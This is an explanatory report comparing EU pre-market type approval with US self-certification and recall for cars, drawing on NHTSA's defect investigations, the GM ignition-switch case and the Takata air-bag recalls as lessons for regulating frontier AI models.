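# Pre-market approval versus self-certification with recall for frontier AI

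## What do pre-market approval and self-certification require?

Pre-market approval and self-certification are two ways for a government to regulate product safety. Under pre-market approval, a maker may not sell or release a product until an authority approves it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the legal standards, and no authority approves it before sale. Governments that rely on self-certification usually pair it with recall, which requires the maker to notify users of a defect and to repair, replace or withdraw the product.

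Most countries require pre-market approval for new medicines and rely on self-certification with recall for most household goods. Cars are unusual because two large, rich markets regulate nearly the same product differently. The European Union must approve a new car design before sale, while the United States lets the manufacturer certify the car's crash safety and acts against defects afterwards. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and can draw on decades of experience with both approaches to cars.

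### One car in two markets

Suppose that a manufacturer has designed a new family car and wants to sell it on both sides of the Atlantic.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) governs vehicle approval in the European Union. Under it, an approval authority certifies that a "type" of vehicle, meaning a group of vehicles that share certain listed features, satisfies the requirements. Type approval is therefore pre-market approval of one representative design, which then covers every unit built to it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, write the main rules, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the technical annexes. Many of the detailed requirements are UN Regulations, international vehicle rules that the EU has adopted into its own law.

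The manufacturer applies to one authority in one member state and submits drawings, data and sample cars. Technical services, which are laboratories designated by the authority, run the tests. If the samples pass and the authority finds that the factory has adequate arrangements for building cars that match them, it issues a type-approval certificate. The certificate is valid in every member state, according to *Type Approval process*, a guide from RDW, the Dutch approval authority.

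After the authority approves a type of car, the manufacturer signs a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type. The employee who signs must have the power to bind the company legally. Nobody may sell or register the car without a valid certificate. The authority therefore judges the design based on a few samples, and relies on the manufacturer's declarations, backed by spot checks, for nearly all the cars that customers drive.

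The European authority can stop sales before they begin by refusing approval. Under the European Union regulation, it must refuse approval if it finds that a car presents a serious risk to safety, even if the car meets every written requirement. A manufacturer that is refused approval may not apply for approval of the same type in another country.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards under a 1966 federal law. These are minimum performance standards for features such as brakes, tyres, seat belts and roof strength. Manufacturers do the testing, and Canis (2021) notes in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a report for Congress, that NHTSA does not verify in advance that vehicles comply. NHTSA publishes the step-by-step procedures it writes for the independent laboratories it hires to check cars. *OVSC Mission*, the agency's description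 of its compliance office, advises manufacturers to test more stringently than those procedures to leave a margin of safety. The procedures are only a guide, however, and in a 2020 notice NHTSA restated its longstanding position that the test conditions in the standards apply to the agency's own compliance testing.

Under the United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer also certifies to the dealer at delivery that the car meets the standards, and it fixes a permanent label to the car, which American drivers can find on the door jamb. No official countersigns the certificate, but the manufacturer may not issue it if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

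*49 U.S.C. § 30112* makes it illegal to sell a car that breaks a standard or lacks the manufacturer's certification. But no federal official examines a new car's crash safety before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys a selection of new cars from dealers and has them tested. Canis says the testing happens at the agency's own facilities, while NHTSA says independent contractors do all of it. If a car fails, or if complaints point to a fault, the agency can investigate and, after hearing from the manufacturer, order it to notify owners and remedy the problem. The United States Code also requires a manufacturer to do both without an order once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety.

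This recall power covers defects even in cars that meet every written standard, because the United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury. Europe's duty to refuse a compliant but dangerous car is based on the same idea, that no list of tests covers everything that can go wrong. The European authority applies this idea before sale, and the American one applies it after.

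### Who attests, when the state acts, and what it judges

A legislature can make three separate choices about regulating safety, which are treated as one when the two regimes are described as state control and industry self-regulation. It must decide who attests to safety (the maker, a third party that the maker pays, or the state), whether the state can act before sale or only after, and whether the examiner judges a product or the maker's process. Process approval covers the maker's methods of testing, updating and managing risk, rather than one product.

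Real regimes combine elements of pre-market approval and self-certification. In Europe, a laboratory tests a car's design and a public authority certifies it. The manufacturer pays the approval fees and certifies each car. The authority mainly judges the product, but it also checks the factory's production arrangements, which is a modest form of process approval.

Europe also requires every member state to have a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale or in use and must work independently of the approval authority. Under the European Union regulation, it must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, so a country that registers two million vehicles a year must test at least 50. If the authority finds a serious risk, it requires the manufacturer to correct the problem. If the manufacturer's response is inadequate, or the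 danger is urgent, national authorities can ban sales or order a recall.

The United States requires approval before sale for exhaust emissions. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Mobile Sources Compliance Monitoring Program*, every class of vehicle needs an emissions certificate from the agency, valid for one model year. The imaginary family car would therefore need government approval for its exhaust before being sold in the United States, while its maker would certify the brakes itself.

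| Regime | Who attests | When the state can act | What the examiner judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Authority for the design, relying on designated laboratories; maker for each car | Before and after sale | A representative design and the maker's production controls |
| US crash safety | Maker | After sale | Individual models already on the market |
| US vehicle emissions | EPA | Before sale, anew each model year, and after | A class of vehicles |

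The strictness of the standards is separate from the method of approval. The *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, lists equipment that the EU requires and the United States does not, including drowsiness warnings for drivers and systems that help them keep to the speed limit. By design, the list leaves out any rule that only the United States has. ETSC nevertheless rates the US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans as more stringent than the EU's. That standard is due to apply from September 2029 unless a court case overturns it. A country could adopt Europe's list of required equipment and keep self-certification, or do the reverse. A difference in road deaths between the two markets is therefore weak evidence about pre-market approval itself.

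### False approval and false rejection

Any gatekeeper with imperfect information will sometimes approve a harmful product (a false approval) and sometimes reject a safe one (a false rejection). A long delay to a safe product is a partial false rejection, because people go without the product in the meantime.

Pre-market approval makes false rejection more likely. The maker has to satisfy the authority before it can sell anything, so doubt counts against the product. Officials also face more blame for approving a dangerous car than for delaying a safe one. Fatal crashes leave visible victims and probably lead to an inquiry, but when a safe car is held up for a year, hardly anyone except the manufacturer complains, because the drivers its better brakes would have saved never find out. New technology runs the greatest risk of rejection because the existing tests may not fit it. European law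 eases this problem by letting a national authority grant provisional approval while the Commission considers an exemption for the technology. The approval is valid only in that authority's country, though other countries may choose to accept it.

Self-certification makes false approval more likely. The maker stands to lose money if it delays a launch, and engineers who overlooked a fault in the design may overlook it again in testing. Nobody outside the company has to check the product before sale. The prospect of recalls and penalties does discourage false approval, and NHTSA describes its testing programme as a strong incentive for manufacturers to maintain quality control, though the agency is judging its own work. The incentive also depends on whether faults are discovered and whether investigators can trace them to the maker.

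These are tendencies, and the details of a regime can weaken or reverse them. A European manufacturer can choose where to apply and pays for the approval it seeks, which gives an authority that wants the business a reason to be lenient. The ban on reapplying elsewhere after a refusal limits this shopping around, but the manufacturer still chooses the first authority. False rejection can also happen under self-certification, because a standard that officials wrote with older designs in mind can outlaw a safe new one.

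### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers train one on enormous quantities of text, computer code and images, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and decline certain requests. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably determine it by examining the parameters. The same model may draft a contract, explain a chemical reaction, write software or operate a computer on a user's behalf, so a regulator cannot work from a short list of uses, as it can with cars, which people mostly drive.

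Models reach the public by two main routes. With a hosted service, the model's trained parameters, or weights, stay on computers that the developer or its business partners control, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model, restrict who may use it, or switch it off. It can also choose staged release, giving a limited group access first and widening access depending on what it learns. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify the weights. People can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge and train away its safeguards.

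Car regulators spend much effort making sure that a factory's output does not drift away from the approved sample. This kind of drift does not occur with AI weights, because every copy is identical. But the behaviour users see also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around the weights, and a developer can change those in an afternoon.

Inspecting a model can't settle what it will do, so developers and outside testers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests in which they give the model tasks and score the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Others measure behaviour, such as whether it stays within the limits of a task or how easily a hostile user can talk it past its safeguards. The results are subject to evaluation uncertainty, the gap between what tests show and what the model can or will do in use.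 Testers may miss the wording or tools that would have brought out an ability, and once a model is public, millions of people try things that no tester thought of.

### Two facts that decide the comparison

For any product, the choice between approving it before sale and recalling it later depends heavily on how much a test before sale can reveal. A crash test is informative because other cars of the same design would perform roughly as the sample did. A short test is much less useful for finding a part that will fail after eight hot summers.

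The choice depends equally on how much harm can be undone after sale. A recall can prevent further injuries by replacing the faulty part in cars that owners bring back. It doesn't help people the part has already hurt, or fix cars whose owners never respond.

The case for approval is strong when tests reveal a great deal and the harm is permanent, but when tests reveal little and repair is quick and cheap, an approval requirement mostly adds delay and recall is the better tool. Frontier models may combine uninformative tests with permanent harm, most clearly when the developer has published the weights and cannot get them back.

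## How does the United States find defects in cars no authority approved?

Under self-certification, American regulators have to find dangerous designs among the cars already on the road. Congress gave this search little thought when it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It expected the agency that became NHTSA to make cars safer mainly by writing standards.

### The 1966 Act and self-certification

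The Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association, was for decades the main source of American vehicle safety standards, and Canis notes that states often used its recommendations in their own rules. Road deaths kept rising. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader argued in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* that cars were needlessly dangerous and that a federal agency should regulate the industry. Both houses of Congress passed the Act unanimously the following year.

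Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, and David Harfst, a lawyer, have studied the Act and its aftermath for decades. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), they write that Congress wanted the agency to use general rules to make manufacturers develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own. Reformers of the time thought older agencies, which decided matters case by case, were slow and ineffective. That view probably helps explain self-certification. Approving every new model would have meant more casework, whereas a single standard bound all manufacturers at once and left each to do its own testing.

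Mashaw and Harfst write that Congress added the power over defects "almost as an afterthought". Lawmakers believed equipment failure caused only a tiny share of crashes, and recalls were the kind of case-by-case regulation they were trying to move away from.

### The shift towards recalls

NHTSA soon shifted from writing standards to recalling defective cars, a change that Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), attributed to the legal environment. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which the agency could hardly supply for equipment that few cars yet had. In 1972 Chrysler won a challenge to a rule on passive restraints, such as air bags, which work without any action by the occupant.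 The court sent the rule back because NHTSA had not described the crash-test dummies precisely enough.

That ruling left one alternative in place, a device that prevented a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers sent Congress a flood of complaints. In 1974 Congress ruled out the device, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened recalls by making repairs free to owners, doubling fines and letting NHTSA issue subpoenas. Courts were also siding with the agency in recall cases. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970, and over 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

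Other scholars have disputed how far NHTSA retreated from rules. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's safety regulations had grown from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002. He added that recall totals were a poor measure of the agency's priorities because they included recalls that manufacturers had started themselves. He thought shrinking budgets, falling public support and the natural life cycle of a new programme explained the trends better than court defeats did.

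Both sides cite a 2004 NHTSA study of what its standards cost. Mashaw and Harfst quote its finding that costs changed little between 1974 and 1986, when no major new standard took effect. Coglianese points to its estimate that the standards cost an average of $268 per car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, in constant dollars. Together the figures suggest that rulemaking paused for about a dozen years and then recovered. Mashaw and Harfst accept that rules returned, but argue that the later ones mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting. Meanwhile, recalls kept growing, which made NHTSA's ability to find defects more important than Congress had planned.

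### From a complaint to a court order

NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and tests them against written standards. These tests can catch a weak seat-belt anchorage, but they are poorly suited to finding a part that fails after years of use or in a way no standard covers. The agency can also question a manufacturer's certification. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's self-certification of the Cybercab, its driverless taxi, after the company deployed the car in Austin.

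Most leads about defects come from owners, who complain online, by telephone or by letter. NHTSA received 75,267 complaints in 2019, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation.

The other main source is manufacturers, which must send NHTSA early-warning reports every quarter under the TREAD Act of 2000. These contain counts of warranty claims, property-damage claims, customer complaints and dealers' reports of faults. Manufacturers must also submit every claim that a defect caused death or injury, and copies of "non-dealer field reports", in which people such as company engineers describe particular failures.

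NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks through all this for patterns. Its investigators score a possible defect by how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone, and the most serious cases go to a weekly meeting of the office's leaders. If the director agrees to investigate, the case moves through these stages:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, which should take 120 days, investigators request information from the manufacturer and analyse its answers.
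2. In an engineering analysis, which should take no more than a year, they inspect and test vehicles and survey owners.
3. If they find a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, a panel of experts from several disciplines may review the evidence. If the panel agrees, the office sends a letter requesting a recall.
4. If the manufacturer still refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that the defect exists and order a recall, and the dispute can go to court.

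Few cases go that far. Nader complained in 2014 that NHTSA had not ordered a recall for 35 years, though Mashaw and Harfst point out that it usually negotiates recalls without an order. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations. Manufacturers have good reason to settle, because a public fight over a defect can hurt sales even if they win.

Once a manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, even without an order, and include a chronology of the events that led to its decision. The deadline runs from the company's own determination, so a reluctant company has a reason to keep studying the problem. The chronology helps NHTSA judge whether the company did so, and the agency can open a separate investigation into late reporting.

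Courts have made a defect fairly easy to prove. The government must show an "unreasonable risk" to safety, and in several 1970s cases judges accepted repeated failures of a safety-related part as enough. NHTSA doesn't have to identify the cause or show that anyone has been hurt. Failures that owners cause, for instance by overloading a vehicle, can also count if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

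NHTSA's power to force recalls is limited, however. In 1988 an appeals court rejected its attempt to make General Motors (GM) recall its "X-cars", whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. The agency had complaints, some of which its own publicity may have prompted, but it could not identify a broken part, and comparable cars behaved no better. The court held that if NHTSA wanted better brakes across the industry, it had to write a standard.

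Penalties for breaking the recall rules were modest for most of this history. In 2015 Congress raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million, and annual inflation adjustments have increased it since. That year NHTSA imposed $470 million in fines for failures to report defects and recalls, compared with a little over $85 million for late reporting between 2009 and 2014.

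### The General Motors ignition switch

NHTSA's worst documented failure to notice a defect involved a cheap ignition switch in small GM cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. The switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" if the driver's knee bumped the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States.

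The warnings began more than ten years earlier, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). In September 2003 an Ion driver told NHTSA that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches and "Unknown or Other".

GM had its own evidence by March 2005, when an employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway after the employee's knee struck the key holder. The employee concluded that a minor impact could easily shut off the engine. GM passed the report to NHTSA under the code for engines and engine cooling. That June a Cobalt owner wrote to GM, with a copy to NHTSA, describing the same fault and calling it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

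In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash found that the ignition switch had apparently been in the accessory position, which had kept the air bags from deploying. A search of NHTSA's website found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off while the cars were moving. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June but classified the crash as involving none of the components on the agency's list.

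Two NHTSA employees read the file, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One noticed that the car's data recorder also showed the ignition in the accessory position, but blamed the air-bag failure on the delay between the car's first and final impacts. In November 2007 the defects office considered investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in the Cobalt and Ion, but decided against it and did not record why. A senior official asked staff to keep gathering information, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the task.

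By the time GM announced the recall, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles, though only three mentioned a death. GM had also submitted about 2,000 death and injury reports, about 90 of which involved at least one death. Many of these complaints and reports concerned other problems, so the totals overstate how visible the defect was. The trooper's report is stronger evidence of a missed chance, because the trooper identified the mechanism almost seven years before the recall.

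By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. GM agreed in 2014 to pay a civil penalty of $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, for reporting the defect late. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. The auditors examined NHTSA's conduct and did not assess whether GM had told the agency everything it knew.

### What the auditors found

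The auditors concluded that the failure reflected how the defects office normally worked. In 2014 a single employee screened all complaints, about 330 each working day, while spending half the day on other duties. The employee judged each complaint within seconds and set about 90% of them aside. Eight colleagues examined the rest more closely, but four of them told the auditors they didn't consistently search for similar complaints.

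Early-warning reports did little to compensate. A vehicle has perhaps 15,000 components, but manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 broad categories, and NHTSA declined to advise them on which to choose. Staff told the DOT Office of Inspector General that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor" or similar phrases instead. NHTSA could inspect companies' records but had never done so to check these reports, relying on what the defects office's director called the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

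The auditors made 17 recommendations, and Congress offered NHTSA more money if it carried them out. Canis wrote in 2021 that the agency appeared to have done so. The defects office also grew, from 54 full-time employees in its main divisions in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Yet the number of preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses it opened each year barely changed, and when the DOT Office of Inspector General did another audit in 2023, it found that most investigations still ran far past their deadlines.

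| Type of investigation | Target (days) | Average time open, 2018–19 sample (days) | Average time open, 2021 sample (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Review of a petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

In the earlier sample, 26 of the 27 investigations missed their targets, as did seven of the eight in the later one. The real delays were longer than the averages, because many of the investigations were still open when the auditors counted. The apparent improvement in 2021 is unreliable for the same reason, since the newer investigations had had less time to build up delays.

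Delays also occurred before investigations began. In September 2021, 182 possible defects were under review, and staff had not recorded a priority score for 74 of them, including reports of fires and fuel leaks. In one case, the office declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act after their discussions. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the conversation.

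NHTSA accepted most of the 2023 recommendations but rejected the idea that slow investigations meant weak enforcement. It said it pressed manufacturers to fix defects before and during investigations, and sometimes kept a case open after a recall to check that the remedy worked. This is a fair objection to judging the agency by closing dates alone, but it doesn't explain the missing scores or the forgotten conversation. NHTSA also refused to adopt a standard procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, arguing that it needed flexibility, though it agreed to record the results.

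### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA's workforce has since fallen 30%, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 active employees in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Fortune (2025) gave a slightly higher count of 805 for fiscal 2024, up from 675 a year earlier. The Trump administration dismissed some employees in February 2025, and by July more than a quarter of the agency's employees were leaving under financial incentive programmes, according to *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

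After the first cuts, an agency spokesman said that NHTSA had grown by 30% under the previous administration and was still considerably larger than it had been four years earlier. That growth implies a workforce of roughly 620 before the expansion, so the agency is probably smaller now than it was then. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, but the advocacy article *Don't Throw Auto Safety in Reverse* reported that several members of the defects office had lost their jobs.

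NHTSA has kept opening investigations despite the cuts. A law firm's review, Mondaq's *Driving Into 2026*, counted over 30 that the agency had opened or upgraded since January 2025. But opening an investigation takes far less work than finishing one, and the agency was missing its deadlines even while it was growing.

### What it takes to notice harm

More data might not have exposed the ignition switch defect sooner. NHTSA already had the trooper's report, but officials later told the auditors that in 2007 they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy. Three employees assigned to review air-bag incidents had no training in air bags. Under self-certification, the government does not have to learn how each new design works before it is sold, but investigators still need that knowledge to recognise a failure. In 2015 NHTSA had 13 people looking for possible defects across the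 American vehicle fleet, and 20 investigating those selected for further work.

Investigators also need information that does not come entirely from the manufacturer. Companies usually learn of faults first, but they choose how to describe them and can lose money if those descriptions lead to a recall. Mandatory reporting is therefore much more useful when an agency checks the underlying records and punishes omissions. Owners' complaints and police reports are a separate source, as the trooper's search showed, but someone has to read them together. A complaint about stalling and a crash in which the air bags failed look unrelated until an investigator knows that the same switch controls the engine and the air bags.

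A regulator that relies on reports after release needs evidence linking the harm to a product. Investigators can usually identify a crashed car's make and model, and the car may contain the broken part and a recording of the last few seconds. Someone harmed by a fraud or cyberattack carried out with an AI model may be unable to tell that a model was involved, let alone which one. An AI regulator would therefore need developers to keep records that could link the harm to a model, and the power to inspect those records.

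Finally, officials have to be willing to act before they are certain. The courts had ruled that NHTSA did not have to prove why a part was failing, but its defects office favoured investigations that were likely to end in recalls. That was a sensible way to ration a small staff, but ambiguous cases had to wait for more evidence, which often comes from more crashes.

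## How much harm do vehicle recalls prevent?

The harm a vehicle recall prevents depends largely on how many owners get the repair, and how soon. The repair is free, but US federal law does not require owners to get it. Dealers may not sell new cars with unrepaired defects, and rental companies may not rent out cars with such defects, but used-car dealers may sell them.

### How NHTSA counts repairs

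NHTSA tracks the response with the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that the manufacturer has remedied, after subtracting those scrapped, exported or stolen. The formula, from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), is:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles that a dealer inspects and finds in no need of repair count as remedied. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, of which 5,000 have been scrapped, exported or stolen. Dealers repair 60,000 and find that another 2,000 need no work. The completion rate is 62,000 ÷ 95,000, or about 65%.

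The subtraction is sensible, since a crushed car cannot hurt anyone, but mistakes in it can inflate the rate. If the manufacturer wrongly classified another 10,000 cars as unreachable, the rate would rise to 73% with no extra repairs. NHTSA cannot verify the numbers of repaired and unreachable vehicles that manufacturers report. In the recalls of Takata air bags, manufacturers classified up to 30% of vehicles as unreachable, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). One organisation found that as many as half of vehicles in transit were wrongly recorded as unreachable.

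NHTSA usually weights its averages by the number of vehicles in each recall. Fiat Chrysler completed 100% of a 2020 recall of about 700 vehicles and 86% of another recall of about 3,000. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but the weighted average is 89%.

Two official figures are often quoted for the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired. NHTSA calculated a weighted average of 62.1% for the major manufacturers' recalls of 2018 to 2022. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018. That figure comes from NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). Both figures count repairs about 15 months after a remedy became available. They differ mainly because 2018 had the highest rate of the five years NHTSA studied in 2021. NHTSA's *2025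 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an even higher figure for 2018, because it includes heavy vehicles and school buses and may weight recalls differently.

| Published | Recalls covered | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Light vehicles, 2014–18, weighted | 59.8% |
| August 2021 | Light vehicles, 2018 only, weighted | 68.6% |
| January 2025 | Major manufacturers' light vehicles, 2018–22, weighted | 62.1% |
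| March 2026 | All vehicle types, 2018 only, weighting not stated | 73.0% |
| March 2026 | All vehicle types, 2024 only, weighting not stated | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | All vehicle types, 2012–22, weighted | 65.8% |

One huge recall can also lower a weighted average. Subaru's repair rate for 2015 was 29.0%, but 85.1% without its Takata recalls. Overall, about a third of recalled vehicles are still unrepaired 15 months after the repair becomes available, though this varies widely between recalls.

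### What raises and lowers the rate

A vehicle's age affects whether it gets repaired after a recall more than any other factor. In NHTSA's 2021 study, the completion rate was 79% for recalls whose oldest vehicles were up to three years old, 62% at four to nine years, and 45% at ten years or more. Among Toyota Camrys recalled in 2013, 88% of the 2013 models were repaired, compared with 37% of the 2003 models. New cars go back to the dealer for warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them, but manufacturers lose track of owners as cars are resold. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles get a new owner or a new address every year.

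Delay also lowers the repair rate. Manufacturers can expect to repair roughly 80% of the vehicles when they offer a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, but only about 50% when the remedy takes a year. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. Owners of about 31 million vehicles waited more than six months. Some of this effect may be due to the vehicles' age, since the Takata recalls combined old cars with scarce parts.

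The share of recalled vehicles that are remedied varies widely by manufacturer. For vehicles recalled between 2018 and 2022, it was over 80% at Subaru and 49% at BMW. NHTSA warns against ranking manufacturers by these figures, because the companies recalled cars of different ages for different faults. Age, delay and manufacturer were the three best predictors in NHTSA's statistical model, but its predictions were still off by more than ten percentage points in about four recalls out of ten.

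Owners respond more readily to a recall when the defect sounds dangerous. GAO found research suggesting that they take faults in fuel systems more seriously than faults in seats. Many owners of cars with Takata air bags did not understand that the air bag could explode and throw metal at them. They thought it might fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Bae and Benitez-Silva argued in *Information Transmission and Vehicle Recalls* (2013) that NHTSA should resume assigning a hazard level to every recall, as it did before 2001, and have manufacturers explain the rating to owners. They expected this to raise repair rates.

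Even a free repair takes time. In a 2018 survey of Takata owners, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not acting, and only half would travel as far as ten miles. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls handled by over-the-air software updates have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. In 2024, recalls that used such an update for at least part of the remedy covered 6.8 million vehicles, or 23% of all vehicles recalled that year, and 5.1 million of them were Teslas. These updates have probably helped raise the latest average completion rates. However, completion rates measure only whether the cars received the update, not whether it fixed the fault.

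### The Takata air bags

The largest recall in American history, of air bag inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata, had nearly every feature that lowers the completion rate. The inflators used a small explosion of ammonium nitrate to fill the air bag. Years of heat and humidity can degrade this propellant so that it burns too violently, bursting the metal canister and spraying fragments at the people in the car, even in a minor crash.

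Honda recalled a small number of cars in 2008, and the first American death followed in 2009. Early recalls covered only the batches that Takata believed it had made incorrectly. As inflators from other batches ruptured, the recalls spread to more manufacturers and, from 2014, to tens of millions of cars. By January 2021 they covered about 67 million inflators in US vehicles from 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The number of vehicles was lower because many had two of the inflators, though news reports often give it as 67 million.

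Suppliers could not make replacements fast enough. By October 2015, manufacturers had replaced only 22.5% of the 23.4 million inflators then under recall. The following month NHTSA took control of the schedule, which it does not do in ordinary recalls. It directed scarce parts first to the cars at greatest risk, judged by their age and exposure to heat and humidity. An independent monitor oversaw the work until the end of 2020.

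Manufacturers also had to do much more than send a letter. They contacted owners at least monthly by post, telephone, email and social media, and offered free towing, loan cars and repairs at home. State motor vehicle departments wrote to millions of owners on their own letterhead, and NHTSA reports that such letters produced two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' notices alone. In Virginia, emails from a toll-road operator were eight to ten times more effective than other methods. These figures come mostly from the companies' own trials, and NHTSA acknowledges a lack of peer-reviewed research on what persuades owners to act.

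The Takata recall worked, but slowly. Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018) reported that 16.7 million of 50 million recalled inflators were still in cars at the end of 2018. GAO found that the completion rate was almost 80% by January 2024. CarDealershipGuy News reported that the vehicle-history company Carfax counted over 4.8 million vehicles with unreplaced inflators in 2026, down from 6 million two years earlier. The remaining vehicles are roughly one in eight of those recalled.

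Some owners were almost impossible to reach. Honda tried more than 300 times to contact the owner of a 2002 Accord that it had recalled in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The owner never had the car repaired, and its air bag killed someone in Kentucky. Before another fatal crash, Ford sent the car's owner more than a hundred notices and had someone visit the owner's home, Claims Journal (2022) reported. Ford said it had completed 97% of its Takata repairs.

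NHTSA had confirmed 18 American deaths by January 2021 and 28 by September 2024. The 28th death had happened in Alabama in 2018, so not all of the ten added to the count after January 2021 were new. At least 400 people have reported injuries.

Some governments have forced owners to get recalled cars repaired. Australia and Japan barred unrepaired cars from registration, and Australia reached a completion rate of 99.9%. *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the trustee of a fund for Takata's victims urged every American state to require the repair for registration. California already refuses to renew the registration of cars with open emissions recalls. NHTSA cautions that a similar rule for safety recalls would fall hardest on poorer households, which own more of the older cars and may have no other transport. But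 these households also face most of the remaining danger, and mobile repairs and free loan cars would reduce the burden on them while still getting the inflators replaced.

The most recent Takata recall came before anyone was hurt. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with a different type of inflator, which contains a drying agent. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that none of these inflators had ruptured, but ageing tests and computer simulations had shown that the propellant could degrade. The companies knew what to test for because earlier Takata inflators had killed 28 people.

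### The same inflators in Europe

Carmakers also fitted Takata inflators to cars that European authorities had approved before sale. Type approval did not expose the defect, so Europe, like the United States, had to rely on recalls. Testing for approval probably could not have exposed it, because the authorities test new cars and the propellant takes years to break down. Takata had also given carmakers false test data, for which it pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States in 2017.

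Stop-driving orders from Stellantis, which owns both Chrysler and Citroën, allow a rough comparison of how quickly the United States and Europe acted. In November 2022, after reports of three deaths that year, Stellantis told owners of 276,000 older Dodge and Chrysler cars in the United States to stop driving them immediately. Citroën first gave a similar order in May 2024, to owners of C3 and DS3 cars in southern Europe. In June 2025, after an air bag killed a driver in Reims, the French government demanded that all unrepaired C3s and DS3s come off the road, and Citroën extended its order across Europe.

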